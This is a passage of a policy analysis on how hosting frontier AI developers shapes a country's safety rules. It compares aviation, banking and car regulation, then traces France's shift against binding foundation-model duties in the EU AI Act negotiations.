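The evidence so far is modest. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of these cited the Act, and 47% of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That leaves roughly 100 non-EU companies, about 3% of the sample. Many of them may simply be obeying the law, since the Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in Europe. The more telling evidence is that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with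 elements of the Code of Practice to keep access to the European market.

Governments have been slower to follow. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes the Act as procedural and open-ended, which gives other countries less fixed content to copy. This matters little for the dispute with Leicht, because the EU does not need other countries to copy its law before it can make OpenAI test a model. A better test will come if the European Commission orders an American developer to change a model and the US government objects. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable only in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

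Most countries cannot rely on the Brussels effect. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain, for example, has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets.

### Withheld models

In the example, the non-host rejects the rule because it is certain to lose the models. If it puts the chance of losing them at $p$, the rule is worth $6 - 2 - 5p$, which is positive when $p$ is below 80%.

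Developers have so far withheld models much less often than that. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, where losing access to models is also a political worry. Europeans had to wait for the strongest model of the day only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Even then, European software developers could use the model from the start.

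An 11% chance of losing models worth 5 is an expected loss of only 0.55, so the non-host would keep its rule. But these figures mostly reflect data protection law, and they end before the AI Act's rules on models became enforceable. A rule that required expensive changes to a model could lead to many more refusals, particularly in a small market that a developer would be willing to give up. GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation is. A non-host that gave up its safety rules to keep the models could still lose them to an order like the one in June 2026.

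### What officials learn from developers

Contact with developers can raise or lower officials' estimates of harm. Officials captured by the industry might put the harm at 3 when it is 6. But officials who see worrying test results before the public does might raise an estimate that was too low.

British history gives this idea only weak support. Ritchie and colleagues write that impressive work by companies such as DeepMind began to raise concerns in Britain about catastrophic risks around 2012. But regulatory discussion at the time was about bias and discrimination, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligence. British policy changed only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which people in countries with no AI laboratory could also use. The government then set up an institute to study the dangers and hosted an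 international summit, but it did not regulate the development of frontier models.

One likely reason is that companies decide how much officials see. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help governments and the public understand the risks. They would place duties on the company as a whole, perhaps once its yearly research spending passes a threshold, so that the law also covers risks such as sabotage by employees. A host country can enforce such duties much more easily than other countries can. On this view, though, governments gain this knowledge partly through regulation, and hosting a developer does not guarantee it.

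A government can also learn about the risks without hosting AI developers. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an AI safety institute or a similar testing body, none of which has enforcement powers. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle to strict rules, non-host countries with good testing institutes should by now have stricter rules on developers than those without.

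### Why companies ask for rules

Frontier developers sometimes ask governments to regulate them. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate. Soon after, he and two other OpenAI leaders called for an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems. They wanted less capable models exempted from such requirements.

Rivalry gives companies a reason to make such requests. Like rival states, they face a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. American developers, unlike rival states, share a government that can pass a law making all of them wait. Rules may also calm public fears. If the original rule reassured customers enough to bring developers 5 in extra business, its net cost would fall from 10 to 5, and a host would adopt it even though it prevents only 6 in harm.

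On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for limits on AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

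In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. He would let the government block a model's release or even its training. He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.

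These proposals are plausibly sincere. OpenAI said its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as opposing broad pre-emption, which would let a federal law override state laws, and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted cheap, predictable regulation would probably ask for broad pre-emption and weaker liability. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that calling for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

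Evidence also supports the self-interested reading. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in the company, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. Anthropic made its proposal less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that calls for new restrictions were building in Washington. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. The voluntary steps may also slow AI less than they appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate measures the safety benefit, however, and a six-week delay could still lose Anthropic a good deal of business.

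A company can have both motives. Its effect on the host's rules depends more on whether it keeps supporting a proposal once legislators add penalties and a limit that would stop its own next model. OpenAI's proposal is too vague to test this way. Amodei's is harder to dismiss because it would give the government a power it could use against Anthropic.

### Who gets the blame

Public anger may also push a host country towards stricter rules. Its citizens live near the laboratories and can vote out the politicians who allowed a dangerous model to be trained. When an AI system causes serious harm, those politicians will have to explain why they did not use their powers to prevent it.

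AI misuse may harm other countries before it harms the host. Leicht expects some of the earliest and worst damage to occur in middle powers, because their populations are wealthy and their governments are less prepared. Canadian voters could be just as angry as Americans about an attack carried out with an American model, but their government could not have stopped the model from being trained. Blame should therefore lead to stricter rules on developers mainly in host countries. It could also have the opposite effect there, because a government that has praised and funded a developer may prefer to play down an incident.

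### Telling the mechanisms apart

With these additions, a host adopts a rule when $B_h > C$, and a country without developers does so when

$$B_n > sC + pW$$

Here $B_h$ and $B_n$ are the harm that each country's version of the rule prevents, $C$ is the cost to developers, $s$ is the share of $C$ that falls on the non-host, and $W$ is what the country loses if developers withhold their models. Governments have to guess most of these quantities, and either country could be stricter under plausible guesses. Theory alone is therefore not enough to determine whether hosting developers loosens or tightens safety rules, but the mechanisms would produce different patterns.

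| If this drives policy | Then one should see |
| --- | --- |
| Protection of national champions | Lenient rules for domestic developers and strict ones for foreign companies |
| Capture | Rules that require little beyond what the leading companies already do |
| Rivalry between states | Hosts that relax their rules when a rival catches up and accept limits that bind both |
| Threats to leave | The most lenient rules where developers are small enough to move |
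| Reach | Hosts that regulate training and testing, and non-hosts that regulate use or invest in defences |
| Knowledge | Rules that tighten after confidential test results, before any public incident |
| Industry demand | Rules that follow the leading companies' proposals and bind their rivals too |
| Blame | Rules that follow public incidents, even when officials already knew of the danger |

Changes within one country would show the industry's effect on regulation more clearly than comparisons between countries, which also differ in their legal traditions and politics. Google's transfer of authority over its AI work from London to California is a useful example. The British government now has less of an industry to protect, which should make it more willing to regulate, but it also has less power over the people who decide when to train and release a model.

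## What do aviation, banking and car-making show about regulating national champions?

AI law is only a few years old, but governments have regulated aircraft makers, banks and car companies for decades while relying on them for jobs and exports. These industries therefore provide more evidence of how host countries treat companies they cannot easily replace.

### Aviation

Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has a limited staff. Regulators in other countries do the same. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that let it hand over more kinds of tasks and reduced its role in choosing who did them.

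Boeing's 737 MAX went through this programme. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who did this work for the FAA reported "undue pressure".

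The MAX had new flight software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, and months before the second, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. The FAA's head of safety later told the committee's staff that he had not known about the analysis.

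The committee's report attributes the crashes partly to regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report also says that the FAA office that oversees Boeing reviewed MCAS after the first crash and concluded in a draft that it broke no rules. A fully independent regulator might have approved it too, although Boeing had played down the software's importance to officials. Congress had also pushed for more delegation, and a law approved 24 days before the Lion Air crash instructed the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, according to *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*, Counsel Stack's annotated copy of the aviation statute.

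#### Who grounded the aircraft first

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. By 12 March, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had followed. That evening the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Boeing's chief executive had meanwhile assured President Trump by telephone that the MAX was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

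This looks like a host protecting its champion, though the FAA said it was waiting for data. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS activates. The other regulators had no better information than the FAA, but they required less evidence before acting.

Some of the countries that acted before the United States had national champions of their own. France, Germany and Britain build parts of Airbus aircraft, and China was developing a competitor to the 737 during a trade dispute with the United States. It is hard to separate caution from rivalry in their decisions. Singapore, Mongolia and Oman are a more useful comparison because they also acted before the United States but had no large aircraft maker to protect.

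The FAA has sometimes acted quickly against Boeing. In January 2013 it grounded the 787 nine days after a battery fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, though nobody had died. In January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded aircraft with the same panel the next day. The defect was obvious in both cases, while in 2019 the agency had to infer it from flight data. Boeing's importance may therefore have led the FAA to require more proof without making it unwilling to act.

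#### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that the act banned putting undue pressure on employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. The act also repealed provisions of the 2018 law that had pushed the agency towards faster approval and fuller delegation. It required the FAA to approve those employees directly and appoint safety advisers to work with them, according to the committee's summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*.

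But Boeing's employees still certify much of its work. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* notes that the law kept the basic framework of delegated certification. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again.

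### Banking

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with more capital is safer but usually has higher costs. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion in loans, and the first bank's government requires capital equal to 8% of those loans while the second's requires 3%. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than deposits do, the first bank's extra $5 billion of capital costs it $500 million a year. It would have to charge half a percentage point more on every loan to earn the same profit as the second bank, and could easily lose a large corporate customer as a result.

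The political scientist David Singer built a theory of international regulation on this trade-off. *Capital Rules* (Singer 2004) treats a financial regulator as an agent of its legislature. Legislators will intervene if banks collapse or if strict rules cause domestic banks to lose business to foreign ones. In calm periods, the regulator can usually satisfy them by leaving the rules alone. After a crisis, it has to tighten the rules. If foreign competitors face looser ones, it cannot protect both stability and competitiveness on its own, so it has a strong reason to seek an international standard. A regulator whose banks seem safe and are winning business has no such reason and will probably resist a standard.

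The Basel capital accord of 1988 fits this well. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debt, when the largest American banks had lent more than twice their capital to developing countries. Congress passed a law in 1983 that required regulators to set minimum capital standards and to encourage other governments to strengthen theirs. Japanese banks, which had much less capital, were meanwhile gaining business and came to hold over a third of international lending. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, which foreign banks in New York and London might have to meet. Japan then agreed to negotiate. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted loans and other assets, to apply from the end of 1992.

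The accord was meant to make banks safer and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". The Cato Institute, which quotes this passage from the accord in a critique, doubts that common capital rules achieve either aim and that the second is desirable.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) give a less flattering account of the accord in *Redistributive Cooperation*. They argue that politicians sometimes propose international rules to solve a problem at home, and that these rules may deliberately take wealth from foreigners. American voters resented helping the banks, and the banks did not want expensive rules. An international standard let American politicians regulate the banks while shifting some of the cost to Japanese competitors. Oatley and Nabors note that agreement came only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to make the existing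 arrangements untenable. This pressure would have been unnecessary if every country had expected to gain from the accord.

Both accounts explain why the United States wanted common rules, but they differ on whether harming Japanese banks was the purpose or a side effect. The final terms give some support to Singer's view that it was a side effect. Japan won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the standard much easier to meet while the Tokyo stock market was rising. A government that mainly wanted to hurt Japanese banks would probably have refused. But Oatley and Nabors are right that Japan did not enter the agreement freely, which matters for anyone hoping to repeat it. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, also gives the leading role to the dominant financial centres, the United States and Britain. She argues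 that politics matters more when other countries have little reason to copy the centres' rules and the centres suffer as a result.

Lobbying over an international standard can bring back the leniency that the standard was meant to prevent. The second Basel accord, published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. *Distributional Consequences* (Lall, 2014) describes intense battles over the second and third accords between large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets. The Basel Committee wrote the third accord after the 2008 financial crisis, when politicians and central bankers blamed the old rules. *Managing risks, preventing crises* (Jeric) traces the accord to that backlash.

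### Cars

Germany's car industry employed roughly 750,000 people in 2013, and several of its most profitable companies specialised in large, heavy cars. In June of that year, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit new cars' average emissions to 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2020. Angela Merkel's government prevented the member states from approving the deal and later proposed phasing in the limit until 2024.

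Germany got much less than it asked for. Under the November 2013 compromise, each manufacturer could leave out the most polluting 5% of its new cars in 2020, but had to count all of them from 2021. The final rules also included "supercredits", which let a manufacturer count a very clean car more than once. If a company sold 900 cars that emitted 100 grams each and 100 cars that emitted 40 grams each, its true average would be 94 grams. Counting each of the cleaner cars twice would lower the official figure to about 89 grams.

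In October, three members of the family that controls BMW had given Merkel's party a total of €690,000. The party and the family denied any connection with the dispute. Merkel had reason to protect so many jobs without a donation, so the wish to protect a national champion can explain her position without regulatory capture. The rule applied to every car sold in the EU, whoever made it, so Germany could not relax it for its own manufacturers alone. Instead, it used its vote to weaken the limit for all manufacturers.

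#### How American authorities caught Volkswagen

The Volkswagen scandal concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and a failure to enforce existing rules. EU law already banned, with a few exceptions, "defeat devices", which switch off or weaken a car's pollution controls outside official tests. Volkswagen installed software that turned the controls fully on only when it recognised a laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and in 2014 published results that raised suspicions. California's air regulator investigated, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of cheating. Some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

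Most of those vehicles were in Europe, where Germany's regulator had failed to stop the cheating. The United States had much less to lose by pursuing Volkswagen, because few Americans drove diesel cars and the company had its headquarters and most of its workers elsewhere. US authorities obtained a civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and another $4.3 billion in penalties in 2017. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

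The EPA had also pursued American companies for conduct like Volkswagen's, so the Volkswagen case doesn't show that regulators are simply tougher on foreigners. In 1998 the agency reached a settlement with seven makers of truck engines, including the American companies Caterpillar and Cummins, over devices that let engines pollute more on the highway than in tests. The settlement cost the industry about $1 billion. The EPA's experience with such devices probably helps explain why it pursued Volkswagen, though the German company's small stake in the American economy must have made that easier.

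Europe's response was mixed. In October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke, member states agreed to new road tests but decided that, from 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit during those tests. A stronger regulation followed in 2018. Since September 2020 it has allowed the European Commission to check cars itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle, so manufacturers no longer answer only to national authorities.

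### A common sequence

| Industry | Leniency | Accident or scandal | Tighter rules | Common rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | FAA delegates most MAX certification tasks | Crashes of 2018 and 2019 | US law of 2020 | Some joint work on pilot training |
| Banking | Little capital behind foreign loans | Debt crisis of 1982 | US law of 1983 | Basel accord of 1988 |
| Cars | Weak checks on diesel emissions | Volkswagen scandal of 2015 | EU regulation of 2018 | New powers for the Commission |

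In all three industries, regulation was lenient before an accident or scandal and stricter afterwards. A strong push for common international rules came only in banking. But these cases are famous because something went wrong. The table would leave out any industry whose host regulated it well enough to prevent disasters, so it cannot show how often hosts are lenient.

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 is an exception to the sequence. The United States then had the world's largest car industry, and Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade. The law followed years of worsening smog, rather than a single accident, and environmental protection had become popular with voters. Ford warned that the law could halt car production. The government later postponed several deadlines, but manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters, which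 clean exhaust gases, to most new American cars in 1975. A host country can therefore impose a demanding rule on a powerful industry before a disaster, if enough voters want it.

The contrast with the Act may also help explain why the push for common rules was so strong in banking. American emission limits applied to every new car sold in the country, so a Japanese or German manufacturer could not undercut American carmakers there by selling dirtier cars. Capital rules apply to the bank, so a lightly regulated foreign bank could offer an American company a cheaper loan. AI rules could be of either kind. A test that every model must pass before sale resembles an emission limit, while a restriction on how a developer trains its models resembles a capital rule and gives the developer's home country more reason to want other countries to adopt it.

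The 787 battery fire departs from the sequence at a different point. American safety investigators found in 2014 that both Boeing and the FAA had made mistakes in certifying the battery, but in 2018 Congress told the agency to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. An accident without deaths was apparently not enough to change the direction of policy.

### Where AI differs

Like aviation, AI has few leading companies, and most are in two countries. That should make a common standard easier to negotiate than one for thousands of banks. But Japan accepted the Basel accord partly because its banks needed access to New York and London, and it was an American ally. China is a strategic rival, and its AI developers depend much less on American customers.

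AI also changes far faster than these industries' rules did. Congress passed its certification law 26 months after the Lion Air crash. The Basel minimum applied in full more than ten years after Mexico's announcement. AI developers may replace a model several times before a law written in response to it takes effect.

AI harms may also be harder to reverse. Regulators grounded the MAX fleet within days, and governments can put new money into a failing bank. A government can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a foreign state has stolen. If such a model helped someone start a deadly epidemic, tightening the rules afterwards would not undo the harm.

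A government that waits for a disaster before it tightens AI rules therefore takes a larger risk than the FAA took with the MAX. The 787 case suggests that near misses may not persuade it to act sooner. One hopeful difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on all frontier developers in November 2026 without a disaster forcing them to, whereas American regulators sought common capital rules only after the debt crisis.

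## How did France come to oppose binding rules on foundation models?

In 2023 France, with German and Italian support, tried to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the EU's AI Act. Eighteen months earlier, French officials had themselves drafted binding duties for general-purpose AI. Mistral, the most promising French developer of foundation models, did not exist when they drafted those duties, but it was seven months old when France opposed the binding rules. Germany had done something similar in 2013, when it used its vote in the EU to weaken an emission limit that threatened its carmakers.

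We can therefore compare France's position before and after it gained a developer worth protecting. But ChatGPT also appeared in between, and the proposals under negotiation changed, so the developer may not explain all of the difference.

### What France proposed in 2022

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. Software for screening job applicants counted as "high-risk" and had to meet a list of requirements, while general-purpose models had no requirements of their own. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, then began to amend the proposal. Its presidency rotates every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts. According to a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Slovenia suggested in 2021 that general-purpose AI should fall under the Act only when somebody put it to a regulated use.

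France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and went further. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. The provider would have had to manage risks, meet standards for its training data, write technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. It would also have had to monitor the system after release and give information to companies that built on it. It would have checked its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

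Two exceptions weakened these duties. A provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and acted against misuse it learned about. The draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies. EU law generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of no more than €50 million, so Mistral, which had 22 employees in 2023, would probably have been exempt.

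The French draft placed binding duties on the company that made the general-purpose system, and France refused to accept such duties for foundation models in 2023. The draft did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, and both its scope and its first exception depended on use. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* therefore goes too far in describing the draft as regulating foundation models regardless of how people use them.

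### The breakdown of 10 November

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament adopted a much broader position than the French one, covering every foundation model regardless of its use or its developer's size. It would have required developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their training data, document the model and register it in an EU database. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in the trilogue, the closed-door negotiation that settles most EU laws.

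Parliament's negotiators had already compromised before France objected. At a trilogue on 24 October, they moved towards a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, turned this into a draft in early November. The draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks and submit to audits. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the Commission alone would have enforced certain duties and could have demanded access to a model. Taylor Wessing expected the upper tier to affect mostly companies from outside Europe.

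On 10 November, at a technical meeting that should have been routine, France and Germany asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn. Parliament's representatives left early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, later said that as he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* summarises a report by the news service Euractiv that France led the opposition and then won German and Italian support.

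### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate those. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a "model card", a document describing a model's abilities and limits and how its developer has tested it. A new governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period without correcting the breaches, the EU could study the problem and then introduce sanctions. The paper set no minimum amount of testing, so a developer could perhaps have complied with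 a card that reported very little.

The governments also rejected the two-tier system, which would have placed the heaviest burden on OpenAI and Google. This is odd if they only wanted to protect their own developers. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that if a code bound only the large, mainly American providers, customers would trust smaller European ones less. They may also have hoped that Mistral would soon be large enough for the upper tier, though this is not in the article.

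Parliament was unimpressed. Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament wanted in the Act. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn. That fairly describes the three governments' position in the autumn talks. France had given up the binding duties on providers that its 2022 draft had contained, but it had never proposed anything as broad as Parliament's text.

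### The December deal

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but relied on model cards, some extra monitoring of the most powerful models and a non-binding code. By 6 December another draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted most models released with their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under a free and open-source licence. The exemption would have suited Mistral, which had released its first model this way in September.

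Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | All foundation models | All, without tiers | All, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Main duties | Risk reduction, data checks, documentation, registration | A model card | Documentation and copyright duties; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
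| Legal force | Binding | Code of conduct with compulsory model cards | Binding, with a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | From August 2026 |

France lost on the main points of the joint paper. The duties are binding, the tiers survived and the Commission can impose fines. Developers had a year between the start of the duties in August 2025 and the start of fines, similar to the observation period France had wanted. But the fines began on a fixed date, regardless of how developers had behaved.

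Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues instead that the three governments' front was largely successful, because the deal removed most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed. This credits France with too much, because Parliament had already given up equal duties for all models in October, before the front formed. The Spanish draft of early November is a better baseline, and the losses from that draft were smaller. For example, the deal dropped the duty to submit to audits, but it still requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce systemic risks.

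President Emmanuel Macron evidently did not think he had won. On 11 December he told an audience in Toulouse that the planned rules were "not a good idea", as Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) reports. He warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, according to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*.

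#### France's last conditions

The member states still had to approve the deal. According to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, France led a late attempt to change it in January 2024. Germany agreed to support the text on 30 January, after the Free Democrats, a liberal party in its governing coalition, dropped their objections. France was then the last holdout. It gave way on 2 February, and the vote was unanimous.

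Accounts differ on what France gained by waiting. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* lists two gains, a promise to update the threshold for systemic risk regularly and a reference to business secrecy in the preamble. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard". But Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) says France backed down on its two remaining demands, a higher threshold and a narrower duty to disclose training data. Both accounts can be true if France obtained assurances about how the EU would apply the Act but almost nothing in its binding articles. Briganti (2024) likewise describes France's doubts as postponed to the implementation phase.

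The French government was also divided. The newsletter cur.at reports that the culture ministry, which wanted to protect authors and artists, opposed the economy ministry's criticism of the Act. The interior ministry was content because the Act contained several exceptions for law enforcement. Some ministries can therefore gain from AI regulation even in a country with a promising AI company.

### Did Mistral and Aleph Alpha move their governments?

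The French and German governments said they wanted to help domestic developers. In November 2023 the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "before regulating, we must innovate" and named Mistral as a promising company. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said at a press conference held by the developer Aleph Alpha that if Europe had the best regulation but no European companies, "we haven't won much". TIME reports both remarks. In June, Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions".

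It is harder to show that the companies' lobbying produced this policy. According to the Foo report for Reuters, which cites unnamed sources, both companies lobbied their governments. Most of the detail comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups, the French Observatoire des Multinationales and the German LobbyControl. All three oppose corporate influence on principle, so their facts are more useful than their conclusion that the two start-ups and American technology companies "captured" the process.

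#### Cédric O and Mistral

Much of the French evidence concerns Cédric O, who was France's digital minister when the French presidency circulated its draft in May 2022. That year he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made European rules differ from American ones. By 2023 he was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In June he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives attacked Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He also sat with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

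O's change of position looks like a clear case of the revolving door between government and industry, but he was also reacting to a different proposal. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and French senators criticised his role. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes how the American physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety organisation, told him publicly that former officials should stay out of politics related to their old job. However, the French draft of 2022 spared small companies, while Parliament's duties applied to start-ups as much as to Google, so someone who owned no shares in an AI company could also have supported the first and opposed the second.

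Mistral had access to senior policymakers. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Macron also invited the company to dinner at the Élysée Palace with another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. His account is striking evidence of influence, but he did not work for Mistral, and his post, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, does not mention the AI Act.

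Mensch told TIME that Mistral had publicly argued for regulating applications and that this was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture". The French representation in Brussels said that France had defended proportionate regulation since the negotiations began.

#### Aleph Alpha

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers and state secretaries from June to November 2023. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the entire cabinet at a government retreat in August. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the models, a position the German government then took. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had advised officials on technological capabilities that lawmakers should consider.

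One of Aleph Alpha's public statements complicates this account. On 24 October the company joined an industry association and two other developers in signing the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories said they were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach" but rejected training compute as the criterion for the tiers. They wanted all developers to document their models and test them internally. For closed models, they also wanted EU-approved outside testers to try to make them misbehave before they reached the market, and independent auditors to check them afterwards.

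The joint paper came less than four weeks later and asked for much less regulation than the statement, so the governments did not simply copy it. Perhaps Aleph Alpha privately wanted looser rules than it supported in public. Andrulis said the same month that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all". But the statement shows that at least some European developers would accept binding duties if these fell mainly on closed models.

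After the deal, both companies were satisfied. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said that a lot of work had led to significant improvements near the end. The capture theory predicts this reaction, but one would also expect it if both companies had exaggerated the danger during the negotiations.

### Other explanations

#### Strategic autonomy

Haziyev (2025) argues in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, that France took this position because its centralised state and long-standing wish for strategic autonomy led it to favour innovation and European champions. Haziyev argues that Germany cared more about legal clarity and managing risks.

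France's long-standing worry about depending on American technology cannot by itself explain why it drafted binding duties in May 2022 and fought them in November 2023, since the worry was present both times. It more plausibly explains why France valued Mistral so highly once the company existed. A less worried government might have given less weight to a start-up with 22 employees.

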